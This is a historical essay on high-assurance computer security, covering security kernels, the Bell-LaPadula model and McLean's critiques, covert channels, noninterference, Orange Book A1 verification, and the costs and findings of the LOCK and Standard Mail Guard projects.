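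Qubes OS, a desktop system that uses Xen, comes close to Rushby's picture of separate machines with a few wires between them. Users keep their work, banking and casual browsing in different virtual machines, and the network drivers run in another. The virtual machine that controls the rest has no network connection. An attacker who breaks into the browser or a network driver still has to get through Xen or one of the permitted connections to reach the others. The trusted computing base includes Xen, the controlling machine's software and the processor, so it is a good deal larger than a classic security kernel but much smaller than that of an ordinary desktop system.

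An enclave is an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. Intel's version, SGX, lets an application keep secrets without including the operating system in its TCB, although the operating system can still refuse to run it. The software left in the TCB can be very small. But the processor is also part of the TCB, and in 2018 researchers used a flaw in Intel's processors, which they named Foreshadow, to read secrets out of enclaves.

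Phones combine several of these methods. Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor that protects encryption keys and fingerprint or face data, and it runs a customised version of the L4 microkernel. On recent iPhones, a small monitor controls the tables that map memory, so an attacker who gets into the main kernel can't simply rewrite them. Android has added a small hypervisor that can block the phone's own Linux kernel from accessing the memory of selected virtual machines. These parts are small, but they protect only some of what is on a phone. For most messages and photos in use, the TCB still includes the main kernel, which has millions of lines of code.

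## The security policy: what "secure" meant in the proofs

A proof that a trusted computing base is secure needs an exact statement of the policy it enforces, and a security policy model gives that statement in mathematical form. The best-known model, named after David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, came out of work the Air Force funded at MITRE between 1972 and 1976. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) took their basic concepts from general systems theory, a mathematical account of systems of any kind, but their rules are fairly simple.

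### Subjects, objects and labels

The model divides a computer system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. Subjects are users and the programs running on their behalf, and objects are mostly files. Each has a security level, which consists of a classification, such as Secret, and a set of compartments, such as the special category for nuclear weapons information. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. For example, if one level is Top Secret without the nuclear compartment and another is Secret with it, neither dominates the other. A subject has a clearance and, for the work it is doing, a current level that may be lower.

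A subject can open an object in four modes. Reading shows it the contents, appending lets it add to them without seeing them, writing allows both, and executing allows neither. A state of the system is a list of which subjects have which objects open and in what mode, together with all the levels and a table of permissions. Bell and LaPadula called a state secure if every entry on the list meets three conditions:

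- **The simple security property.** If a subject has an object open for reading or writing, the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification. People often shorten this to "no read up".
- **The \*-property** (pronounced "star property"). The subject's current level dominates the object's level if the mode is reading, equals it if the mode is writing, and is dominated by it if the mode is appending. The short form is "no write down".
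- **The discretionary security property.** The table of permissions allows that subject to open that object in that mode.

The second condition, the \*-property, is meant to stop Trojan horses, such as the rigged model that a Secret-cleared programmer could have planted at the Data Services Center. When an analyst runs the model on Top Secret data, the model's current level must be Top Secret. It then tries to append what it has read to a Secret file that the programmer can open later. The simple security property allows this because the analyst is cleared for both files, and the programmer can easily arrange the permissions. The \*-property prevents it because a subject working at Top Secret may not append to a Secret file. If the analyst logs in at Secret instead, the program can write to the Secret file but can't open the Top Secret data.

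Military rules for paper documents had no equivalent of Bell and LaPadula's rule, which forbids a program that is reading classified data from writing to a file with a lower classification. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that the military trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into unclassified papers, but a computer user cannot vouch for every program. An earlier system, Adept-50, instead allowed the write and raised the classification of a job's output to match the most sensitive data the job had used.

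All three conditions concern secrecy. They allow a Secret program to append rubbish to a Top Secret file that it can't read. This would have worried commercial customers, who often cared more about keeping records accurate than keeping them secret.

### The Basic Security Theorem

Bell and LaPadula wrote a system as Σ(R, D, W, z₀). R is the set of requests that subjects can make, D is the set of decisions the system can give, and z₀ is the initial state. W is the set of actions, each of which consists of a request, a decision, the state before and the state after. A system is secure if every state it passes through is secure. The Basic Security Theorem then runs:

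Σ(R, D, W, z₀) is secure if and only if z₀ is secure and every action in W meets two requirements for each of the three properties:

1. Any access that the action adds has the property, judged by the levels and permissions in the new state.
2. If an existing access would lack the property in the new state, the action removes it.

The proof is an induction over states. The initial state is secure by assumption. Now suppose that the state after n − 1 actions is secure, and consider an access in the next state. Either the last action added it, and requirement 1 guarantees that it has the property, or it was there before, and requirement 2 guarantees that it would have gone if it lacked the property. So the next state is secure too, and the same reasoning covers every later one. (The 1976 version was false on a technicality, because its definition of a secure system ignored the initial state.)

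Bell and LaPadula thought this made security relatively simple to maintain, since a system only had to check each proposed new state. Schell went further in 1979, telling an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed the model precisely would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory tested the Basic Security Theorem in his 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He replaced the \*-property with roughly its reverse, which lets a subject write to any object at or below its own level. A program can then copy secret information into an unclassified file or, in McLean's example, into the Washington Post. The theorem still holds, by the same induction. It would hold for almost any definition of a secure state, because the proof relies only on security being a property of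 single states.

McLean granted that Bell and LaPadula wanted only to show that their notion of security was inductive, and he blamed later readers for treating the theorem as a reason to trust the model. That trust has to come from the definition itself and from a separate, much harder proof that a real kernel obeys it.

### Trusted subjects

The definition caused problems almost as soon as MITRE applied it to a kernel for a small computer, the PDP-11/45. Some necessary programs, such as Rushby's print spooler and backup programs, have to write down. A backup program reads files at every level and has to write them back at their original levels when a disk fails.

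Bell and LaPadula dealt with this by applying the \*-property only to a chosen set of subjects. Subjects outside the set are "trusted", and may read at one level while writing at a lower one. The theorem still holds, but secrets are now guaranteed to stay where they belong only if every trusted subject keeps the levels apart, and the model has no rule for how a trusted subject should do so. The model also does not limit the number of trusted subjects. If a designer declared every subject trusted, the \*-property would hold automatically and would stop no Trojan horses.

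The proof therefore does not cover the exempt programs. An evaluator has to show by some other method that a backup program, for example, never puts Top Secret text into a file marked Secret, even when someone is trying to make it do so.

### System Z

McLean's more famous objection concerned changes to the labels. In June 1986 he described an imaginary computer, System Z, on an ARPANET discussion list, and he developed the argument in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). System Z starts in a secure state and can perform only one kind of action. When any subject asks for access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access.

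Each resulting state in System Z is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition. Everything is at the same level, so nobody is reading up or writing down, and the table contains the permission. But anyone can read anything after asking once. McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate, because such a definition leaves out how the system gets from one state to the next. The Orange Book had described the \*-property as sufficient to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information, and McLean held that System Z disproved this.

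Defenders of the model replied that it assumes labels don't change in this way, which is known as the tranquility principle. McLean answered that the principle was not in the 1976 version of the model, which most people used, and that one of the rules in that version changes the level of an object. Practical systems also need such changes, since the military declassifies documents. Others answered that the model was only a framework for describing systems. McLean pointed out that, in that case, showing that a system conforms to the model does not show that it is secure.

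Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accepted that System Z meets the definition. But Bell argued that "secure" in the model was a technical term covering three chosen aspects of security, and that anyone who wanted a fourth could add it. Bell compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which is useful although it leaves things out. Bell also noted that the 1973 report did include tranquility, in a strong form under which levels never change, and proposed a weaker form under which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it.

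Bell also described a case in which a designer might want System Z's rule. Soldiers carry a computer to a forward observation post, and if the enemy is about to capture it, the machine must overwrite every file and then mark the empty files unclassified. Mass downgrading is harmless here, but the example also supports McLean's point. As Bell acknowledged, the model doesn't represent the overwriting, so a machine that wipes its files before relabelling them looks the same in the model as one that relabels them with the secrets still inside. In Bell's story, a person has to notice the odd rule and ask the designer whether it is intentional.

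The two men disagreed more about what a model is for than about the facts. Their exchange shows that a proof of the three properties does not establish that secrets stay secret unless somebody also restricts who can change labels and when. It does not show that any actual kernel had System Z's flaw, and neither paper names one that did. McLean's replacement restricted changes of level but still let a user lower a file's classification while nobody had the file open, which McLean admitted was too lax. He suspected that there was no single concept of security and that each kind of system might need its own.

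### Covert channels

Even without trusted subjects, information can leak through covert channels, the shared resources that the model does not treat as data. Butler Lampson of Xerox introduced the term into the open literature in 1973, but people working on military systems already knew of the problem.

MacKenzie and Pottinger give an example that uses a file lock. Most systems refuse to let one user change a file while another is reading it. Suppose a Trojan horse working at Top Secret and an uncleared accomplice can both open the same unclassified file. The \*-property lets the Trojan horse read the file but not write to it. At agreed moments, the Trojan horse opens the file to signal a 1 or leaves it alone to signal a 0. Each time, the accomplice tries to write to the file and notes whether the system refuses. All these accesses obey the model, but the accomplice receives Top Secret data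 one bit at a time.

This is a storage channel because the lock stores the bit. In a timing channel, the receiver measures how long something takes. For example, a Trojan horse could keep the processor busy until a particular clock time, and a second program could read the message from when it got to run. Other users' activity makes such signals unreliable, but the sender can repeat them or use an error-correcting code.

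Designers could close some channels by giving each user a private version of the shared resource, but this often slowed the system badly. The team that rebuilt IBM's VM/370 around a kernel concluded that they could at best slow the channels to an acceptable rate.

The Orange Book took a similar approach. It classed a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. Developers had to search for storage channels at class B2 and above, and also for timing channels at B3 and above.

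How much these speeds matter depends on the size of the secret. The standard US government cipher of the period used a 56-bit key, while a megabyte of data is about 8 million bits.

| Speed of the channel | Time to leak a 56-bit key | Time to leak a megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit every 10 seconds | 9 minutes 20 seconds | about 2.5 years |
| 1 bit per second | 56 seconds | about 93 days |
| 100 bits per second | about half a second | about 22 hours |

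The limit of 1 bit per second protects large collections of data reasonably well, although a Trojan horse might well run unnoticed for three months. The limit gives almost no protection to an encryption key, and anyone with the key can decrypt whatever it protects.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI International proposed a definition that starts from what users can observe. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), they called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

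To make this exact, let w be the whole history of commands given to the machine, in order, with the name of the user who gave each one. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after that history. For a group of users G, let purge(w, G) be the same history with every command from a member of G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a group H if, for every possible history w and every user u in H,

out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u).

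A system is multilevel secure if, for each level x, the users who are not at or below x do not interfere with those who are.

The file lock fails this test. In the full history, the Trojan horse opens the file on behalf of a Top Secret user, and the system refuses the accomplice's attempt to write. If the Top Secret user's commands are deleted, the attempt succeeds. The accomplice sees different results, so the system is not secure, whether or not a lock counts as an object. System Z also fails if each user keeps the level they started with, because an uncleared user can read text that a Top Secret user typed, and deleting the Top Secret user's commands removes that text.

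The definition covers timing channels only if the model includes time, so a proof about a model without a clock does not rule them out. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that out(w, u) contains all the information the system gives a user, and they did not try to describe what users learn by other means.

The definition is too rigid for many real systems because it forbids any visible effect. Rushby's encryption device interferes with everyone on its network, since the encrypted text depends on the secret message. An officer who declassifies a report also violates the definition. A channel that leaks one bit a year fails the test just as a fast one does, so slowing a channel to the speed the Orange Book accepted does not help a system pass.

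Goguen and Meseguer had anticipated part of this. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt trusted processes from the policy, and wanted designers to specify and verify each exception. Their notation can express the rule that one group may affect another only through certain commands, or that only a designated security officer's changes to permissions take effect. In *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, a 1992 SRI report, Rushby worked out how to handle chains of permitted flows. Such a policy can let secret data reach the public through a declassifying program, for instance, but not directly. This improves on a blanket exemption because it shows exactly where the information gets out. But it does not limit what the program releases, so someone still has to check the program.

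Noninterference also had technical difficulties. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean examined extensions that protect a system's secret output as well as what secret users type in, and found that handling cause and effect properly meant treating the programs themselves as input. Ryan's survey *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that the usual method of refining a design step by step into a program tends not to preserve security properties. For example, a programmer might fill in a value the design left open with something that depends on a secret. A proof that the design is secure may therefore not carry over to the code. Still, noninterference became one of the most influential ideas in the field, and the LOCK project adopted it as its policy.

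### The Military Message Experiment

The Navy and ARPA tested whether people could work under such a policy in an experiment at the headquarters of the US Pacific command in Hawaii between May 1977 and September 1979. Staff in the operations directorate used a program called SIGMA on 25 terminals to receive, file, draft and send military messages. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system with no security kernel, but its designers made it behave towards users as though it had one.

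In *User Interface Multilevel Security Issues in a Transaction-Oriented Data Base Management System*, a MITRE design paper for the experiment, Ames (1976) describes some of the difficulties in advance. Parts of a message can have different levels. The address lines are unclassified, the text may be Secret, and individual paragraphs may be lower. When a user searches all their messages for a word in the subject line, the search has to run at the user's highest level, so the list of results is at that level too. If the user then wants to edit an unclassified message on the list, the \*-property forbids the system to pass the message's number down to an editing program running at the unclassified level.

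The user can read the number off the screen and type it in again, which moves the same information to a lower level by hand. Ames argued that the system might as well pass the number directly, provided that designers strictly limited how much it could send and in what format, and kept a record. Error messages raised a similar problem, because an unclassified program could send a command to a classified one, but the classified one could not reply that it had failed to understand.

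*Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes a preliminary design that enforced the \*-property strictly and had no trusted processes. Under it, a user who wanted to send an unclassified reply to a Secret message could not use the automatic reply function, which filled in the addressees, subject and references. Early discussions showed that users would not accept this. The designers added a trusted process that could move information to a lower security level, and SIGMA required the user to press a key to confirm each such transfer.

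Interviews at the end of the experiment showed that few users understood the security model, or what the confirmation key and the lights showing the security level were for. Many thought the key was an unnecessary bother. But most did not find the controls too restrictive, and nobody objected to choosing a classification before starting to write a message. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the controls were tolerable and did not make the system less useful.

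This is decent evidence that people can work with labels and a relaxed \*-property, and that they would not work with a strict one. It is much weaker evidence that the relaxed version was secure. The confirmation key was meant to stop a rigged program from downgrading information without the user's knowledge, but a user who presses it out of habit, without knowing why, would probably approve the rigged transfer too. The experiment did not test this, and its users may have been unusually careless about security. They worked in an area cleared for Top Secret, and many had arrived after the initial training, which had emphasized security more.

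Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and McLean, all at the Naval Research Laboratory, drew on this experience in a security model for military message systems, published in 1984. They replaced the general rule and its exemptions for trusted programs with rules about the work itself. One rule allows only a user acting in the role of downgrader to lower a classification. An officer could judge whether such a rule was right, which few of SIGMA's users could have done with the \*-property.

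## Verified design: what class A1 required and what it cost

To earn an A1 rating, a developer had to connect a security policy model to a finished product in several steps, with mathematical proof for part of the way. For B3, a convincing argument that the design obeyed the model was enough. For A1, the Department of Defense required the developer to:

1. state the policy as a formal model and prove that the model was consistent with its own axioms;
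2. write a formal top-level specification, which describes in a mathematical language what each function of the trusted computing base (TCB) does, but not how the code does it;
3. show that the specification obeys the model, by formal proof where suitable tools existed and by informal argument elsewhere;
4. show informally that the code matches the specification, element by element;
5. search for covert channels with formal methods (informal ones would do for timing channels) and justify any that remained;
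6. control changes and deliveries, so that every customer received an exact copy of the master version.

A product failed if the evaluators' tests found any design flaw or more than a few correctable errors in the code. The developer also had to compare each new version with the previous one to confirm that it contained only the intended changes. Such a comparison might have caught the trap door that Honeywell shipped with Multics.

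A design proof shows that the specification obeys the model. A1 did not require a code proof, which shows that the program implements the specification.

For a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model, the developer proves that each function in the specification, such as one that opens a file, leaves the system in a secure state if called in one. The Basic Security Theorem then implies that any sequence of calls starting in a secure state keeps the system secure.

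Covert channels need a separate analysis because the model leaves them out. For example, a Top Secret program might fill the disk, and a Secret program would then get an "out of space" error, so the count of free space carries information from the first program to the second. For this analysis, Richard Feiertag of SRI wrote a tool that traced which variables in a specification could affect which others.

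### PSOS, UCLA Secure Unix and Autodin II

Three projects of the 1970s had already tried to verify real systems. SRI began the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, in 1973. It was a complete operating system rather than a security kernel. It controlled access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that give their holder particular rights to an object. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that its specification filled 400 pages. The SRI team did much of the work to prove that this specification obeyed the security model, but little to prove that code obeyed the specification. The team's 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for a "potentially secure operating system".

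Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, points out that the PSOS design also left open how to set the system up securely and how to tell from the distribution of capabilities whether it was still secure. The system had no efficient way to find out which users could reach which files.

Researchers at UCLA, by contrast, spent less effort on specifications and more on verifying the lowest-level code of their kernel, which they built to run Unix securely on a PDP-11 minicomputer. They verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and said they could verify the rest with enough resources, but never finished.

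Autodin II was meant to be a working network carrying several levels of classified data for the Department of Defense. In 1976 the department chose a team led by Western Union, which proposed a security kernel and formal verification, over a rival that mainly proposed adding encryption to existing network technology. But the request for proposals had not adequately defined "kernel" or the requirements for formal specification, and a court fight followed over what "formal specification" meant. The system received its security certification two and a half years late. The department cancelled it in 1982, partly because of its cost and doubts that it would survive an attack, and went back to the encryption approach.

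The UCLA project is the most direct evidence that code proofs were hard, since its researchers knew what they wanted to prove and still ran out of time. Autodin II's problems came at least as much from a badly written contract as from the difficulty of the proofs.

### Why the Orange Book stopped at design proof

The 1979 MITRE draft that preceded the Orange Book had three levels that required proof: one for the design, one for the source code, and one that extended the analysis to the machine code. The first draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, kept two of them as classes A1 and A2. It named an existing system or project as an example of each class except A2, "Verified Implementation", which it described as well beyond the state of the art.

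Schaefer, who helped write the drafts, says that they included class A2 until January 1983. The group then dropped it because its requirements could not be met at the time and would have needed rewriting anyway if code proofs ever became practical. A page headed "Beyond Class (A1)" replaced it.

Later experience supported the decision. One of the few code proofs that anyone finished was for the Encrypted Packet Interface, a network security program of just over 4,000 lines. It used Gypsy, a language and proof system from Donald Good's group at the University of Texas. By a 1987 estimate that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, highly trained specialists on that project verified two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. At two to six lines a day, SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel would have taken roughly 7 to 20 person-years, and LOCK's TCB about 80 to 230 even if the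 effort per line did not rise with size.

Class A1 required formal proof only for the specification, which left a large gap in the assurance. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Walker, who was then directing the Pentagon's computer security effort, rated the risk of error in each part of a secure system. The risk was high for writing the specification and for turning it into code, moderate for the choice of policy and for the compiler, and low for most of the hardware.

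### Boyer and Moore against Neumann

In 1985 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had written one of the best-known theorem provers of the period, argued that a proof about a program's design was nearly worthless, and that nobody should trust the program, until someone had shown that the running program implemented the design. They called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" for one team to write the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and checked it for security, and they complained that the Department of Defense had published standards authorising this practice.

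Boyer had worked on PSOS at SRI with Peter Neumann, who defended design proof. Neumann thought it unrealistic to prove everything from the hardware up because systems keep changing, and the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time evaluators finished with one. He also considered code proofs irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw the purpose of verification as finding flaws, and thought that finding them in the design gave the quickest results.

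Boyer and Moore were right about what a design proof guarantees. If a programmer leaves out a check that the specification includes, the proof still holds even though the system leaks. Neumann was talking about how to spend limited effort, and design flaws are a good place to start because even perfect code would reproduce them. The argument about changing versions also counts against design proofs, though less strongly if the specification changes less often than the code. But the department had promised more than a search for flaws. The Orange Book described A1 as giving "a high degree of assurance that the TCB is correctly implemented", and a design proof supports that only as far as the informal match between specification and code can be trusted.

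### SCOMP and Blacker

Honeywell's SCOMP earned its A1 rating in 1985. Its hardware reduced the work of verifying it. On a PDP-11, Walker explains, a device can write anywhere in memory, so every device driver has to be part of the kernel. Honeywell added hardware that controlled devices' access to memory like any other access, so the drivers could stay outside the trusted software.

According to a 1985 account, the verification tools were often very slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so the verifiers did much tedious analysis by hand. Some of the trusted programs outside the kernel allocated resources for the whole system, so they could pass signals between security levels even when they worked exactly as specified. Schaefer says nobody could verify such programs directly against the information-flow rules, either in SCOMP or in the other kernel-based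 systems of the time.

SCOMP's developers could use only the three tools that the government's Computer Security Center had approved: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology and the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. The Center, by then renamed the National Computer Security Center, published *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989), which set requirements for companies that made such tools. Walker came to think that official approval had done harm. The Center made developers convert their tools to run on its Multics machine while everyone else was moving to stand-alone computers, and approved tools became subject to export controls. Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger that this used up the developers' energy without advancing the technology.

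On early projects such as Autodin II, the System Development Corporation had met the problem that Boyer and Moore described. Clark Weissman, who worked on those projects, recalled that the company first gave formal specifications to its programmers, who treated them as code and could not understand them. It then gave the job to mathematicians, who worked apart from the programmers. The code changed, nobody updated the English design document, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the code. A proof about such a specification may still find flaws, but it comes too late to guide the design.

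The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for protecting the Defense Data Network, which it began in 1984. The company taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the formal team in the programming tools. The formal team also checked the quality of all the design documents, and later of the code, which exposed problems early. On average the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before getting the level of detail right. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

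Even then, the proof covered only part of what Blacker did. The developers proved that its design obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, but they had no practical example of a formal specification for the part that secured communications, and decided that writing one was beyond the state of the art. The rules were also awkward to apply to a network, where it was not always clear what counted as a subject or an object.

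### Which systems received A1

Published accounts disagree about which systems earned the rating. Smith writes that only three products completed A1 evaluations: SCOMP; Gemini's GEMSOS, which Schell helped to develop; and Boeing's MLS LAN, a local network for data at several security levels. MacKenzie and Pottinger name SCOMP and Blacker but not GEMSOS or MLS LAN. Smith may have left out Blacker because the list covers products that companies tried to sell, and Blacker was developed for a particular defense network.

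Together, the two accounts list four systems. In 1982 the drafters had named four candidates for A1: KVM/370, KSOS, SCOMP and an Air Force network called SACDIN. Of these candidates, only SCOMP is on the combined list. Digital was also aiming for A1 with its VAX kernel, but cancelled it before the formal specification was finished.

### What the formal work on LOCK cost

The best evidence on what A1 methods cost comes from LOCK. The main programme ran from 1987 to 1992 and cost about $23 million. Because it was a government contract, staff had to record their hours against more than 300 tasks, under a system that government auditors reviewed. Smith, who worked for LOCK's developer, Secure Computing, sorted the hours into categories and had senior project staff check the results.

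| Activity | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 14% |
| TCB software | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal work on the TCB | 37,581 | 18% |
| LOCK/ix, a version of Unix that ran outside the TCB | 18,250 | 9% |
| Software for the built-in disk encryption | 19,490 | 9% |
| Extra assurance for the encryption | 6,582 | 3% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 17% |
| Total | 211,391 | 100% |

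The 37,581 hours of formal work, about 19 person-years, added 58 percent to the cost of designing, writing and testing the individual parts of the TCB. Smith also reports that high assurance added 26 percent to the cost of the whole programme. That figure includes extra work on the encryption, which followed different rules and did not use formal methods. The formal work alone added about 22 percent. These percentages exclude hardware and programme management.

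Smith thinks the 58 percent somewhat overstates the relative cost, because some of the system engineering and testing was also for the TCB, and counting that work would make the base larger. But a complete A1 effort would have cost more. LOCK never went through an A1 evaluation, because Secure Computing was a new and struggling company and could not risk having evaluators demand expensive revisions. The team had also matched the formal specification to the code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services.

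Counting both programming and formal work, the LOCK team produced about nine lines of trusted code per person per day. This was faster than the two to six lines a day of the Gypsy code proof, and the system was nearly 30 times as large, but the LOCK team proved only the design. They also tried to write code-level specifications in Gypsy, but these became too complex for the software to handle.

The design proof also strained the tools. Of the team's 33,895 lines of Gypsy, 61 percent were lemmas, intermediate statements included only to help the theorem prover. Proofs took so long to run that one mathematician ran three at once on separate computers. Some people on the project doubted that Gypsy's proof checking was sound, but the proofs were too long to check by hand. The mathematicians had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians to read. These gave a better idea of why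 the design was secure, but a reader could miss an error.

### The flaws the team found

Smith also recorded how the team found the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security.

| How the team found the flaw | Share of multilevel-security flaws | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Proving that the design obeyed the policy | 25% | 8% |
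| Matching the specification to the code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

Formal specification, proof and matching the specifications to the code together found 68 percent of these flaws for 47 percent of the effort. The proofs seem to have taken especially little effort, but that excludes the work of writing the specifications they depend on.

These figures give some support to both sides of the argument over design proof. The team found half the flaws while writing the formal specifications or proving things about them, as Neumann would have expected. But it found another 18 percent by comparing the specification with the code, although it had done this for only part of the system. Smith expected that share to rise if the team had compared more of it, which supports Boyer and Moore's worry about the code.

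The 68 percent probably overstates the contribution of formal methods, because LOCK's testing was thin. The project began as research, and formal work took priority over testing when money was short. The team never systematically tested every kind of access between security levels. When Secure Computing first ran such tests on LOCK's successor, it found many flaws in the multilevel controls. Some of these had presumably survived the design proof, though later changes may have introduced others.

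The proofs also came late. To save time, the programmers wrote the code while the mathematicians were still working on the specification, and the proofs were not finished until after system testing had started. The flaws that proofs exposed at that stage were usually in the requirements or design, so they took more work to fix than typical bugs. Smith reports that none of this seriously disrupted the project.

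### The Standard Mail Guard

By 1991 offices had moved from shared computers with terminals to networks of PCs. Military organisations mostly kept a separate network for each security level and carried disks between them. Secure Computing turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, first installed in 1994, which passed email between Secret and unclassified networks. Users on the Secret network had to review each message and confirm that it was unclassified before the guard would send it out.

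The \*-property forbids sending a message from a Secret network to an unclassified one, so the guard's application software had to bypass LOCK's multilevel security, as trusted processes had done in the Navy's ACCAT Guard. The proof now showed that the system kept the levels apart except where privileged software bypassed the controls. The formal policy left the checking of that software to some other, unspecified process. Smith concedes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant. In later releases, the team extended the policy to describe how the guard itself should behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

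In the first release, the assurance came mostly from testing. LOCK had a second mandatory mechanism, type enforcement, which sorted programs into domains and data into types. A fixed table listed what each domain could do to each type. Developers could use it to force data through a chain of checking programs. To confirm that the system enforced the table, the testers had programs in every domain try to reach every other domain and type. They also tried every known attack on internet software and wrote an acceptance test that took over 500 hours to run.

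The developers recorded 1,531 flaws while preparing the first release, about 300 of which came from LOCK. All the inherited flaws were functional errors unrelated to multilevel security. Smith's more detailed figures cover 90 days of the project, during which the whole team found about 205 flaws. The formal assurance team found 39 of them, or 19 percent, and 24 flaws, or 12 percent, concerned multilevel security. Smith's abstract says formal methods could have detected 14 percent of the flaws, but the detailed figures support 12. The study tracked flaws that the assurance team found, so the 12 percent may omit some multilevel-security flaws that only the testers noticed.

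The formal team put in a quarter to a third of the total effort by both it and the testers, and found a fifth of the flaws. Smith concludes that formal work found fewer flaws per hour than testing did. Good testers were also much easier to hire than people with the mathematical training for formal work.

### How the figures fit together

LOCK's 68 percent is the share of multilevel-security flaws that formal work found, while the mail guard's 12 or 14 percent is the share of all flaws that concerned multilevel security, so the figures are compatible. In the guard, formal specification and proof found 51 percent of the multilevel-security flaws. Formal work would have found between 6 and 10 percent of all the guard's flaws, depending on which figures one uses.

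Counting flaws this way gives them all equal weight. One error in the multilevel controls could expose every secret on the machine, while a hundred ordinary bugs might only make it crash. But crashes mattered to buyers too. Smith describes the original LOCK as too unreliable for serious use, despite its proofs, and about half the work of turning it into the guard went into reliability and performance. The guard then went into use around the world.

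Nobody built the same system again without formal methods, so the records can't show how many of the flaws ordinary testing would have caught. They also can't show how many flaws everyone missed, because every percentage is a share of the flaws that were found. The mail guard is not a control, because it started from LOCK's code and had a different purpose. It is also hard to infer costs elsewhere from one project, especially with tools as slow as Gypsy. But LOCK is good evidence that a team in about 1990 could prove the design of a system with over 100,000 lines of trusted code, and that doing so exposed security flaws in a design that programmers were already implementing.

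## Competing explanations for the decline of high-assurance evaluation

The Orange Book's drafters had expected companies to work their way up from C2, but few reached the higher classes. Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, and only 15 of them were at B2 or above: six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
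| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

There were fewer products than ratings, because some companies submitted one version after another. Twelve of the 15 high ratings came after 1990, but evaluations took years, so some of these ratings presumably went to projects that companies had begun in the 1980s. Others went to new versions of SCOMP and to Secure Xenix, a B2 system for personal computers. Lipner reports no new projects aimed at B2 or above once the government had turned its attention to C2. An explanation of the decline therefore has to cover both why manufacturers stopped building such systems and why so few customers bought the ones that existed.

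### Digital's VAX kernel

The security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation built for its VAX computers is the most useful test case for these explanations. Digital was a major manufacturer, the kernel ran the company's ordinary operating systems, and both the manager who cancelled it and the engineers who built it have explained why it was cancelled.

In MacKenzie and Pottinger's chronology, Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study supported it in 1982. A research prototype was running by 1984, but full external testing began only in late 1989. Lipner, who managed the group responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. He told Pottinger three years later that the market was too small and that cancelling made better business sense than selling an unprofitable product.

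By 1990 the VAX models the kernel ran on were slow and expensive next to Digital's newest ones. To finish sooner, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers within a building, and potential users complained. Digital would also have been selling an A1 time-sharing system when much of the market had moved to single-user workstations. The company had plans to deal with all of these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost.

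Moving the kernel to other machines took work. A kernel can safely imitate a computer only if the processor alerts it whenever the software running on top does something sensitive, and several sensitive VAX instructions ran without an alert. Karger and colleagues describe how Digital fixed this by changing the processors' microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction. The kernel ran on five VAX models but not on three others, whose microcode and consoles were different.

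The engineers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and some of them thought it had enough potential users. In a 1991 retrospective, which MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, they complained that export controls would probably have cost Digital many sales, even to close NATO allies. But in their 1990 paper, they had already described the market for A1 systems as limited when explaining why Digital hadn't built an emulator for VMS. So the engineers and their manager seem to have agreed that the market was small but disagreed about whether it was big enough.

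Digital's kernel might also have had more trouble with the evaluators than its engineers expected. Schaefer recalls that the evaluators wanted to limit KVM/370 and another A1 candidate, also built to run virtual machines, to one person per virtual machine, and would otherwise have given both products a D. Even C2 required a system to tie actions to individual people, and these kernels could not identify who was acting inside a shared virtual machine. Schaefer does not name the second product, but Digital's kernel fits the description. Its engineers hoped to meet the requirement by running an operating system rated at least C2 inside each shared machine.

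### Too few buyers

Lipner himself attributes the decline to high fixed costs and too few customers. Designing, proving and documenting a secure system costs about the same whether a company sells ten copies or ten thousand, so the company needs many customers to recover the expense.

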